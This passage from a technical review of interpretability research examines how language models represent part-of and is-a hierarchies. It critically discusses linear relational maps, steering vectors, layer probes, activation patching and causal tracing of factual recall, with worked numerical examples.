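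Cao and colleagues also test other layers in an appendix. They divide each model's layers into lower, mid-lower, mid-upper and upper bands, average each word's hidden states within a band and train probes on the averages. They chart the results but don't discuss them or say whether part-of and is-a relations are clearest at different depths.

The design could answer that question only roughly. If the bands are equal, each covers eight layers in Llama and LLaDA and seven in ModernBERT, so a peak at layer 9 of Llama would look the same as one at layer 16. Averaging could also hide a relation that is clear at only one layer. The embedding has no separate band to serve as a baseline. Each test group has about 22 holonymy links, so a few frequent words could move the apparent peak to another band.

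### Other measurements of part-of

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, also tested part-of, again only at the last layer. They looked for two matrices, $L$ and $R$, such that

$$L e_1 + R e_2 = 0$$

for related pairs and for no others. The error is the average squared length of the left-hand side over related pairs, with the matrices scaled so that it is at least 1 for every unrelated pair. For parts and wholes, the error was 1.11 in RoBERTa, 1.17 in ModernBERT and 1.30 in GloVe, which uses fixed word vectors. For binary antonyms it was about 0.33 in all three.

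Much of this difference comes from the relation itself. Suppose the equation holds for car and wheel, car and windshield, and bicycle and wheel. Adding the equations for the last two pairs and subtracting the one for the first gives

$$L e_{\mathrm{bicycle}} + R e_{\mathrm{windshield}} = 0,$$

so the method has to accept a windshield as part of a bicycle. This follows whatever vectors the model uses. No model could reach zero error on such data, and the high error therefore reveals little about how the model represents parts. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues likewise observe that relations in which each word has several partners are harder to fit.

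Two studies examined model internals but did not report how the encoding of part-of relations varies by layer. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, approximated GPT-J's answers with a linear map from the subject's hidden state. Their source of word pairs includes parts and wholes, but they report the best result from layers 3 to 9 and discuss the non-grammatical relations mainly as a group. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) traced seven relations to attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, with 5 to 15 heads per relation. It lists "Hyponym-of", but not "Part-of", among the relations that cluster in particular heads.

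### From wheels to cities

Because Cao and colleagues excluded names, their results don't cover pairs such as Osaka and Japan. The results could still apply to places if models represented all part-of relations alike, but older work on word vectors gives some reason to doubt this. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) compared several methods on three kinds of part-of relation. One method scored 0.66 on members of groups but only 0.27 on substances and 0.26 on parts of objects, where 1 would be perfect. Another scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on all three. Results for one kind of part may therefore not carry over to another, depending on the method. Sakata and colleagues also find that the directions encoding a hierarchy largely differ between domains.

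Names that span several tokens, such as "New York City", may also depend more on what the layers add to the token embeddings. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained probes at every layer of five models to recover facts about people from their names. Accuracy rose through the middle layers and leveled off in the upper ones, well above what the token embeddings alone allowed. Accuracy for city names might rise in a similar way, even if later layers add no information for "wheel".

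A city normally belongs to only one country, so the windshield problem doesn't arise for cities and countries. A linear map could therefore, in principle, take every city to its country without error.

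## Linear maps from a child concept to its parent

Sakata and colleagues tested whether one linear map can take many members of a hierarchy to their parents, such as cities to countries. In four language models, the maps gave the correct parent for about half to nearly all of the test items, depending on the domain. Each map goes from one layer to a later one. The published layers are weak evidence of where a model encodes the hierarchy, because Sakata and colleagues chose a single pair of layers for each model to get the best scores.

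Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) builds on two earlier methods. One approximates part of the model's computation with a linear map, and the other inverts that map to find a direction for each parent concept.

### Approximating the model's computation

In the prompt "Osaka is part of", let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of "Osaka" after some middle layer. Let $o$ be the hidden state at "of" after the last layer, from which the model predicts "Japan". The remaining layers compute $o$ from $s$ and the rest of the prompt, $c$, so $o = F(s, c)$.

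Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replace this complicated function with its linear approximation around a known state $s_0$:

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J\,(s - s_0).$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every coordinate of $o$ with respect to every coordinate of $s$. It describes how small changes to the state at "Osaka" would change the state that produces the answer. Averaging over $n$ examples of the same relation gives one map for the whole relation:

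$$W = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\bigr), \qquad o \approx W s + b.$$

Hernandez and colleagues used only eight examples per relation. That can be enough because each example provides a full matrix of derivatives. They also fitted a map to the same number of examples by ordinary regression, which uses only eight pairs of vectors, and this map reproduced the model's answers less often. Taking the map from the model's derivatives also reduces the risk that a probe learns the task by itself.

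The averaged derivatives in $W$ are too small, however. When the hidden state changes from one country's to another's, the output that leads to the capital's name changes about four times as much as $W$ predicts. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply $W$ by a constant, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J, an older open model with 28 layers.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, counting how often the linear map and the full model gave the same first token for a new subject. The two agreed more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method got above 6%, even though GPT-J could name the right person for dozens of companies. The researchers suggest that the model may be unable to encode a relation with so many possible answers linearly at a single layer. If so, the upper levels of a hierarchy, such as continents,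 should be easier to encode this way than the lower levels, because they have fewer possible answers.

Several of the 47 relations are steps in a hierarchy, including object to category (76 pairs), city to country (27 pairs), and landmark to country (more than 800 pairs). None of them forms a chain of several levels.

The same method gave much worse results when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's embedding instead of a middle-layer state. They take this as a sign that the first layers add facts about the subject to its representation. That is plausible, but the embedding could also contain information that later layers extract nonlinearly, which a linear approximation would miss.

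### From a map to a direction for "Japan"

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, run the map backwards. Starting from the states that lead to the answer "Japan", they work out what the state of a city in Japan should look like:

$$\tilde{v}_{\mathrm{Japan}} = \text{average of } W^{\dagger}(o - b), \qquad v_{\mathrm{Japan}} = \frac{\tilde{v}_{\mathrm{Japan}}}{\lVert \tilde{v}_{\mathrm{Japan}} \rVert}.$$

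Japan's vector is an average over the prompts whose answer is Japan. The method assigns a new city to the country whose vector has the largest inner product with the city's hidden state.

The matrix $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank pseudo-inverse of $W$. It inverts $W$ only in the directions that $W$ stretches most and ignores the others. An exact inverse would turn the smallest stretching factors into the largest ones and so amplify noise. A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let

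$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, 1),$$

and let the average answer states be $(6, 1.4)$ for Japan and $(-6, 1)$ for France. The first coordinate separates the countries, while the difference in the second is noise. The exact inverse gives $(3, 4)$ for Japan, which scales to $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $(-1, 0)$ for France after scaling. If the state for "Osaka" is $(1, -3)$, it scores $0.6 - 2.4 = -1.8$ for Japan and −1 for France, so the method puts Osaka in France. A rank-one inverse drops the second coordinate. The vectors become $(1, 0)$ for Japan and $(-1, 0)$ for France, and Osaka scores 1 for Japan and −1 for France.

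Chanin and colleagues made two further changes. They averaged the states for all of the answer's tokens, and they took these states from a layer before the last. On Llama 2 7B, the complete method classified 81% of test subjects correctly. Using only the first token and the final layer lowered this to 74%, and a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 73%.

They also found that a country's vector was much better when the map came from other countries. When they estimated the map from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example's answer differed from the one the vector represented and 31% if it was the same. They don't know why. The result suggests that the map describes something about the relation as a whole, which LHE requires when it applies a map estimated on Europe to Asia.

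The vectors can also steer the model. To make it place Osaka in France, Chanin and colleagues subtract the vector for Japan from the state at "Osaka" and add the one for France:

$$h_{\ell} \leftarrow h_{\ell} + \beta\, \lVert h_{\ell} \rVert\, (v_{\mathrm{France}} - v_{\mathrm{Japan}}).$$

They set the strength $\beta$ to 0.075 for Llama 2 7B and repeat the edit at every layer. The edits accumulate because each layer adds to the existing state. In the two-dimensional example, if the layers added nothing, three edits would move Osaka's first coordinate from 1 to 0.53, then 0.07, then −0.38, which is on the French side.

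Chanin and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the original one. This test is easier to pass than that of Hernandez and colleagues, who edited only one layer and required the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

### One map for each level

Sakata and colleagues estimate a separate map for each domain and each step between levels. One map takes Osaka to Japan, another Japan to Eastern Asia, and a third Eastern Asia to Asia. Their Accuracy score is the share of child concepts classified correctly, and their Causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

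Sakata and colleagues collected hierarchies in five domains. For locations, they combined a large set of place names with the United Nations regions. They took the organisms from Park and colleagues and rearranged them into biological classes. The research topics come from OpenAlex, a catalog of academic papers. For persons and organizations, they asked GPT-5 for candidates and kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public database. They label only the locations as part-of and treat research topics as is-a, but information retrieval seems more like a part of computer science than a kind of it.

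Before the experiment, the researchers removed every item whose parent the model couldn't pick in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 places at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. The scores therefore describe how a model represents facts it appears to have learned, although a model can also answer correctly by guessing from the name. Chanin and colleagues mention that GPT-J gives Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. Similarly, the topic name "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior" contains a strong hint of its parent, "Information Systems".

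The main experiments use the same multiple-choice format as the filter, with five worked examples before the question. Each map comes from eight training samples, and the results are averages over five random draws. (Sakata and colleagues attribute the number eight to Chanin and colleagues, who used 20 in their main tests. Hernandez and colleagues used eight.)

To test whether the maps generalize, the researchers split each tree just below its root. They estimated the location maps from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa, so the map applied to Osaka was estimated without any Asian places. The vector for Japan still requires examples whose parent is Japan, because the formula averages over the states for that answer. The test therefore measures whether a matrix estimated from one part of the world works in another, and the method can't find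 a parent for which it has no example.

### Accuracy and steering in Llama 3.1 8B

Sakata and colleagues compared LHE with a support vector machine and with "input averaging", which averages the states of a parent's children to get the parent's vector. Each cell gives the scores for input averaging, the support vector machine and LHE, in that order.

| Domain | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
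| Locations | 0.41, 0.55, 0.68 | 0.42, 0.58, 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29, 0.36, 0.52 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47, 0.63, 0.89 | 0.10, 0.32, 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35, 0.72, 0.93 | 0.07, 0.35, 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44, 0.55, 0.72 | 0.18, 0.28, 0.57 |

LHE ranks first in every domain, even though the support vector machine was trained on some of the test data because it can't predict a parent missing from its training set. One successful edit made the model place Silvassa in Japan instead of India. Another made it identify Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but the same procedure failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

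These scores give every level equal weight, so the step from region to continent, which has at most 22 examples, counts as much as the step from place to country, which has thousands. The continent is also much easier to guess, because a random guess among five continents is right 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% among about 170 countries. Sakata and colleagues chart the scores for each level with a correction for chance, but the averages in the table don't include this correction.

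The maps for different levels also work independently, so their predictions may not form a consistent chain. For the Chinese city of Leping, LHE predicted India as the country but correctly predicted Eastern Asia and Asia at the higher levels. For dolphins, it correctly predicted the order Cetacea but then classified Cetacea as fish. High Accuracy at each level therefore doesn't show that the state for a city contains its whole chain of parents.

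Larger models did not have higher Accuracy. On items that all four models answered correctly, Llama 3.2 3B scored at least as high as Llama 3.1 8B in every domain, with 0.76 against 0.70 on locations and 0.90 against 0.75 on organisms. Both Qwen3 models scored in a similar range. Diera and Scherp's probes were more accurate on larger models, but their smaller models were also much older and weaker.

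### How many dimensions the maps need

Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of the inverse, which is the number of directions it keeps. Accuracy and Causality peaked at a rank of about 150 to 250, and they conclude that the hierarchy occupies a relatively low-dimensional subspace. They selected ranks of 128 for Llama 3.2 3B, 160 for Llama 3.1 8B, 192 for Qwen3 8B and 256 for Qwen3 14B. Each rank is 4% to 5% of the number of coordinates in that model's hidden state.

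This number may have little to do with hierarchies in particular. Chanin and colleagues found that the best rank was about 200 in Llama 2 7B for a mixture of relations that included the past tense of verbs and the instruments that musicians play. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that steering improved up to a rank of 256 and then got worse, while the forward map remained just as faithful at higher ranks. Steering thus gets worse at high ranks because inverting the map brings in noise from weak directions. The best rank depends on both the noise in the estimate of $W$ and the number of dimensions the relation occupies.

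### Decoding transfers between domains, steering mostly doesn't

When Sakata and colleagues tested one domain's map on another domain, Accuracy often stayed fairly high but Causality dropped sharply. For some pairs of domains, the edits almost never worked. A map for persons could thus help identify the parents of organizations even if edits based on it don't change the model's answers about them.

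They also compared the subspaces that the maps use. A singular value decomposition of $W$ gives the directions in the child's state to which the map responds most strongly. They measured the overlap between two domains' top directions with a formula of the same form as $g(k)$, which compared the eigenvectors of real word vectors with those that the co-occurrence theory predicts. Two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about $160/4096$, or 0.04. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them, which fits the failure of steering. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the features that affect the model's predictions lie in largely separate subspaces for locations, persons and the other domains.

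It is less clear what the transfer of Accuracy means. Even when the map comes from another domain, the parent vectors are still computed from states in the test domain. If the state for "Japan" already resembles the states of Japanese cities, a map that preserves some of this resemblance will often select the right country, whatever relation the map came from. Comparing children with parents directly, without a map, would show how much of the Accuracy comes from this resemblance.

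Independent evidence suggests that such maps are less specific than they seem. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied maps of the kind that Hernandez and colleagues introduced to the subjects of every other relation. They concluded that the maps extract coarse properties that recur across relations, rather than encoding distinct relations. For example, a map from cities to countries and one from dishes to countries might both respond to any association with a country, so a map that finds "Japan" for "Osaka" needn't represent that one is part of the other. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues could also compress a collection of maps heavily without losing much accuracy.

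Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains even though their subspaces differ. When they projected the parent vectors onto two dimensions, the vectors clustered by subtree, such as Africa and Asia, and often separated by level within a subtree. But vectors at different levels come from different maps, each with its own matrix and constant $b$, so they could separate by level even if the hidden states did not.

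A second comparison uses topological data analysis, which summarizes the shape of a set of points by how clusters merge and loops form as points are connected at increasing distances. The average distance between summaries was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. But the nouns' vectors came directly from the hidden states, whereas the hierarchical domains' vectors had been passed through a low-rank inverse, averaged and scaled to length 1, so some of the similarity between domains may come from this shared processing. A fairer baseline would apply the same steps to items with shuffled parents.

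### Weak steering in Qwen3 14B

Qwen3 14B had the lowest Causality of the four models in most domains, even though its Accuracy was in the normal range. Of the organisms that all four models answered correctly, LHE classified 80% but could steer only 12%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear.

Their results with a different prompt make this unlikely. In an appendix, they replaced the multiple-choice questions with plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of", again after five examples. The table shows Causality in Qwen3 14B, first for LHE, then for input averaging.

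| Domain | Multiple choice | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| Research topics | 0.24, 0.17 | 0.38, 0.28 |
| Persons | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.78, 0.68 |
| Organizations | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.55 |
| Organisms | 0.12, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.54 |

With sentences, LHE's average Causality rises from 0.35 to 0.62. Input averaging scores higher than LHE on locations and organisms. This method only adds the difference between two average states, so a linear direction is enough to change most of the model's answers about places, but LHE doesn't find the best one.

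The prompt isn't the whole explanation, since Causality also rises in the other models, from 0.56 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.72 in Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 14B therefore still scores lower than they do. Part of the general rise may come from the multiple-choice prompt's instruction to copy one of the listed options exactly. An edit had to overcome that instruction if its target wasn't on the list.

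The remaining gap could be related to the settings. Sakata and colleagues list the layers and rank they selected for each model but no steering strength, and Chanin and colleagues needed different strengths for GPT-J and Llama 2. In addition, the child states for Qwen3 14B come from layer 25 of 40, which is proportionally later than in the other three models, and Chanin and colleagues found that steering works worse with directions from later layers.

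### What the selected layers show about depth

LHE needs two layers, one for the child's state and one for the parent's. The table lists the layers that Sakata and colleagues selected and those that Chanin and colleagues used for their mixture of relations, with relative depth in parentheses.

| Model | Layers | Child layer | Parent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 (0.43) | 15 (0.54) |
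| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 (0.38) | 21 (0.66) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 20 (0.56) | 27 (0.75) |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 25 (0.63) | 28 (0.70) |
| Llama 2 7B (Chanin and colleagues) | 32 | 17 (0.53) | 21 (0.66) |
| GPT-J (Chanin and colleagues) | 28 | 14 (0.50) | 20 (0.71) |

(Chanin and colleagues call the last of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B layer 31, so they count from 0. If Sakata and colleagues do the same, all the relative depths should be about 0.03 higher.)

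All the child layers are in the middle half of the model, and the parent layers come somewhat later. But the child layers range from 0.38 to 0.63 of the model's depth even among models of similar design, and the way they were chosen makes the numbers hard to interpret. The results are therefore weak evidence that a model has computed the parent of "Osaka" by about the middle of its layers.

Sakata and colleagues ran a grid search for the layers and rank with the highest average of Accuracy and Causality, the two scores they report. They don't describe using separate data for this choice, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The two scores can also be highest at different layers, which is a more serious problem for questions about depth. When Chanin and colleagues varied the child layer in Llama 2 7B from 10 to 21, steering worked best with the earliest layers, while classification improved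 up to layer 19. They found the same tradeoff in GPT-J.

Suppose a model had these scores:

| Child layer | Accuracy | Causality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The search would select layer 12, although the parent is easiest to decode at layer 20 and steering works best with directions from layer 8. When the search selects a middle layer, that layer can therefore be a compromise between two opposite trends.

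Sakata and colleagues also varied the child layer with the parent layer fixed, and vice versa. They chart both scores for all four models but don't discuss where the curves rise or fall. The curves would be more useful for locating the hierarchy than the selected layers, although the best child layer may depend on which parent layer they fixed.

The main results use one pair of layers per model for all domains and levels. They can't show whether part-of relations between places become decodable earlier or later than is-a relations between people and professions, or whether "Asia" appears at a different depth from "Japan". Answering these questions would require a separate layer sweep for each domain and level.

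The parent layer, layer 21 in Llama 3.1 8B, is the layer from which the method takes the states for the answer, not where the model stores the concept "Japan". Chanin and colleagues found that layers before the last worked better for this in Llama 2 7B, especially for answers with several tokens, perhaps because the last layers adapt the state to predicting one particular token.

The derivatives in $W$ measure only how the child's state influences the parent's between the two layers, a stretch of three layers in Qwen3 14B. Anything that attention moved from "Osaka" to later positions before layer 25 counts as part of the prompt and ends up in the constant $b$. Chanin and colleagues' method would miss any fact that never appears in the subject's state. They say this may happen when attention adds the fact directly at the position of the answer.

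Measuring causality does not show which layers encode the hierarchy either, because the edits apply to every layer. Chanin and colleagues chose this design because, if they had changed the state at "Osaka" only after layer 20, later positions could already have picked up information about Japan from the unedited layers below. Editing all the layers prevents this, but a successful edit then shows only that the direction matters somewhere in the model.

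Hernandez and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and their results for GPT-J suggest that decoding and steering stop working at different depths. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the linear map stayed faithful from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. They suspect that later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. In support of this, the drop disappeared when they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, which made the sport the next word after the athlete's name. The last layer from which a fact can be decoded may therefore depend on the prompt.

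Across the relations they examined, steering became less effective before the map stopped being faithful. The same happened when they replaced the subject's state with the real state of another subject, so the decline doesn't come from errors in the linear map. They attribute part of the decline to the leak through earlier layers. A model's state at "Osaka" can still contain the country at a layer where changing that state no longer affects the answer.

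## Interventions: which layers the model uses

Activation patching tests which layers the model uses, whereas probes show where a relation can be read. In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) applied patching layer by layer to nouns at different levels of a hierarchy. They report that specific concepts sit at earlier layers than general ones in about 61% to 78% of cases. But they measured properties such as color, not category membership, so the result is weak evidence about where a model represents that a beagle is a dog. Studies of factual recall are more informative, and in them, which layers matter depends on which token's hidden state is changed.

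The interventions in earlier sections don't show which layers the model uses for the relation either. Diera and Scherp changed a probe's answer rather than the model's, and Sakata and colleagues calculated their Causality score by editing every layer at once.

### Turmeric in place of a cherry

Almeida and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using nouns for animals, food and trees. Each test used two prompts. The source prompt described something and named it, such as a yellow spice called "turmeric". The target prompt was an incomplete sentence about something else, such as "The color of a cherry is". The researchers copied the hidden state for "turmeric" into the position of "cherry" and measured how much the score of the answer "yellow" changed. They repeated this at every layer.

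Let $\Delta_{\ell}$ be the change in the score when they patch layer $\ell$, and let $T$ be the five layers with the largest changes. The concept's center of mass (they call it the center of gravity) is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in T} \ell\, \Delta_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell \in T} \Delta_{\ell}}.$$

Suppose that patching gives these changes for a specific and a general concept, and none at other layers:

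| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turmeric | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

For "turmeric", the five strongest layers are 4 to 8. Each layer number times its change, summed over these layers, is $8 + 15 + 24 + 21 + 16 = 84$. The changes add up to 14, so the center is $84/14 = 6$. For "spice", the same calculation over layers 6 to 10 gives $100/12$, or about 8.3. This pair counts as specific before general because the center for "turmeric" comes first. It would also count if the centers were 6.0 and 6.1, so the percentages don't measure the size of the gap.

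This center of mass avoids the bias towards the middle layers that affected Diera and Scherp's version, but it can still be misleading if a concept has effects in two separate groups of layers. Equal changes at layers 2, 3, 4, 20 and 21 would put the center at layer 10, where patching had no effect.

Almeida and colleagues checked whether the choice of five layers matters. With 3, 7 or 10 layers, the concepts ranked in nearly the same order. Rank correlations were mostly above 0.9, but for trees in Llama-2-7B they were only 0.64 to 0.72. All the rankings use the same measurements, so the check doesn't show whether new prompts would produce the same order.

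### How often the specific concept comes first

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the specific concept had the lower center. A random order would give about 50%.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

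Twelve of the 18 combinations of model and category fall in the stated range of 61% to 78%, and four are between 50% and 58%. The lowest and highest values are both for trees.

Almeida and colleagues ran two significance tests on each of the 18 combinations. At the 0.05 level, 16 showed the expected order under the Wilcoxon test, which accounts for the size of the differences, and 14 did under the binomial test, which only counts pairs. The abstract gives a stricter level of 0.01, at which about 14 would pass the Wilcoxon test and about 12 the binomial test.

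In Llama-2-7B, the general tree concepts mostly came first. Specific concepts came first in only 10 of 45 pairs (22%), and a result at least that low would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times if the pairs were independent. The p-value of 0.999 does not reflect this because both tests detect only a tendency for specific concepts to come first. Almeida and colleagues treat the result as an outlier and suggest that the tree hierarchy is too flat, but in Gemma-2-9B, specific concepts came first in 89% of pairs from the same category.

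However, the pairs aren't independent. Each category is compared with its direct members, so all the pairs under "conifer" would share the center for "conifer", and many could change order together if that center moved up by one layer. In a flat hierarchy, a few categories may supply most of the pairs, which could explain how one set of trees gives both 22% and 89%. Because pairs share centers, the order is also less certain than the tests suggest, including where it agrees with the main finding.

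The researchers also patched attention heads one at a time, with inconsistent results. The share of pairs in which the specific concept came first ranged from 0% for trees to 80% for animals, both in Mistral-7B. The expected order was significant on the Wilcoxon test in 6 of 18 combinations, and the reverse order would have been significant in 7 others. Almeida and colleagues infer that concepts are spread across heads, so no single head has a large enough effect. That is possible, but noise could also produce these results. They suggest patching several heads together, which would be a better test.

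### Properties are not parents

The main problem for a study of hierarchy is that the experiment measures answers about properties. The patch for "turmeric" succeeds if the model answers "yellow", so a model with no link between "turmeric" and "spice" could produce the same curve. The experiment therefore compares when specific and general nouns affect answers about their properties, but doesn't show where the model encodes the relation between the nouns.

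The source prompt can also contain the answer. If it describes the spice as yellow before the word "turmeric" appears, attention can carry "yellow" into the state for "turmeric". The patch may then transfer information from the prompt instead of something the model learned about turmeric in training.

The scoring of general concepts may also skew the comparison. The published instructions for building the dataset specify one source prompt for each member of a category, so the score for "spice" may be an average over prompts about individual spices. In that case, the study compares members with their own average. If five spices have centers of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 19, their average is 11, and four of the five come before it. A few late members could therefore produce a figure of 80% even if the model treated "spice" and "turmeric" alike.

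Grok-3, a language model from xAI, arranged the nouns into hierarchies and wrote the prompts and expected answers. A single annotator checked the data, which Almeida and colleagues list as a limitation. Random mistakes in the hierarchy would mostly make the order less clear. It would be a bigger problem if Grok-3 wrote different kinds of questions for broad and narrow nouns, because the questions could then cause the difference in layers.

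Word frequency may also play a part. Almeida and colleagues looked for a link between frequency and order using the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. They left out trees because the corpus lacked most tree names. Six of the 12 remaining combinations showed a significant link, and in four of those six, the specific nouns that came after their category were the more common ones.

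An earlier experiment comes closer to testing category membership. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) examined property inheritance, in which a property of a category carries over to its members. If all birds have some property, robins should have it too. The study used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace of the hidden state whose contents can be swapped between runs to change the answer. In four models, the subspaces that controlled inheritance reflected both the taxonomy and the similarity between nouns. So even when an answer should depend on category membership, the model may partly rely on similarity, such as how much a robin resembles other birds.

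### From the child word to the parent

Research on factual recall directly tests the link between a subject and its answer. Many of its examples resemble part-of relations between places, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The standard account dates from 2022 and 2023, when researchers worked mostly with GPT-2 and GPT-J.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They run "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and save all the hidden states. They then run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle". In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer. The effect of that state is

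$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\mathrm{restored}}(\mathrm{Seattle}) - P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(\mathrm{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15 of 48. Restoring states near the end of the model also had strong effects at the prompt's last token, as expected. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs add facts about the subject to its last token, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

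"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, since the layers add their outputs together. The peak at layer 15 is an average over many facts, so it doesn't show where any particular fact is stored.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves between tokens. They prevented the last token from attending to the subject over a short range of layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and that effect peaked at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before the critical information about the subject.

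Before that transfer, the state at the subject's last token gains many associations. Geva and colleagues multiplied this state by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the same test was applied to the average of the subject's token embeddings, the share was only about 4% in GPT-2. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

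On this account, a model completes "Osaka is part of" in three steps. In the early and middle layers, the state at "Osaka" gains associations such as Japan, Kyoto and food. Information about the relation then moves to the state at "of". In later layers, attention uses the state at "of" to extract "Japan" from the state at "Osaka". In GPT-2, for 68% of the prompts, the top word in attention's output at the last token was the final answer at one or more layers.

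The extraction does more than copy the most prominent word. At the subject itself, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens on average. A researcher who looked only at the highest-scoring words for "Osaka" could easily miss "Japan", even though the model can retrieve it from that state. (The ranking is also approximate, because the unembedding matrix is meant for the last layer.)

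Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a different mechanism for some relations. They applied the unembedding matrix to the state at the prompt's last token after every layer to get the top word at each one. When they asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, then switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19 of 24. In the models they tested, such switches came about two-thirds of the way through the layers. An MLP caused the switch by adding a vector, and inserting the same vector into unrelated text about China promoted "Beijing".

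This route may not apply to hierarchies. It appeared for one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. For animals and their hypernyms, the subject never became prominent at the last token. GPT-2 Medium answered only 30% of those questions correctly, but the pattern was also missing for people and their nationalities, where the model answered 73% correctly. The relation between cities and countries is also many-to-one, so "Osaka" may not appear at the last token before "Japan" does.

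### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the general account but not all of its details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the accumulation of information at the subject's last token as the standard picture, but it also cites newer evidence that several mechanisms add their contributions to the answer.

The role of the MLPs varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the causal tracing on 17 models. The results for GPT and Llama models matched the older account, but in models based on Qwen, attention in early layers contributed more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. The effect was concentrated at the fourth layer. The Qwen-based models include Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which Almeida and colleagues also tested.

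This finding is less secure than the one for GPT. When Choe and colleagues blocked the early attention layers in the Qwen models with the method that had implicated MLPs in GPT, the effect barely fell. They attribute this to a weakness of that method, and they got the expected result when they set the layers' outputs to zero instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) also found that early attention contributes in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but less than the MLPs do. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* had reported a similar early effect in GPT-J, where it probably came from joining the pieces of a name rather than recalling a fact about the thing named.

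*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) supports this reading with a further test that froze either attention or the MLPs at the subject. The results suggested that the MLPs, rather than attention, matter for recalling the fact.

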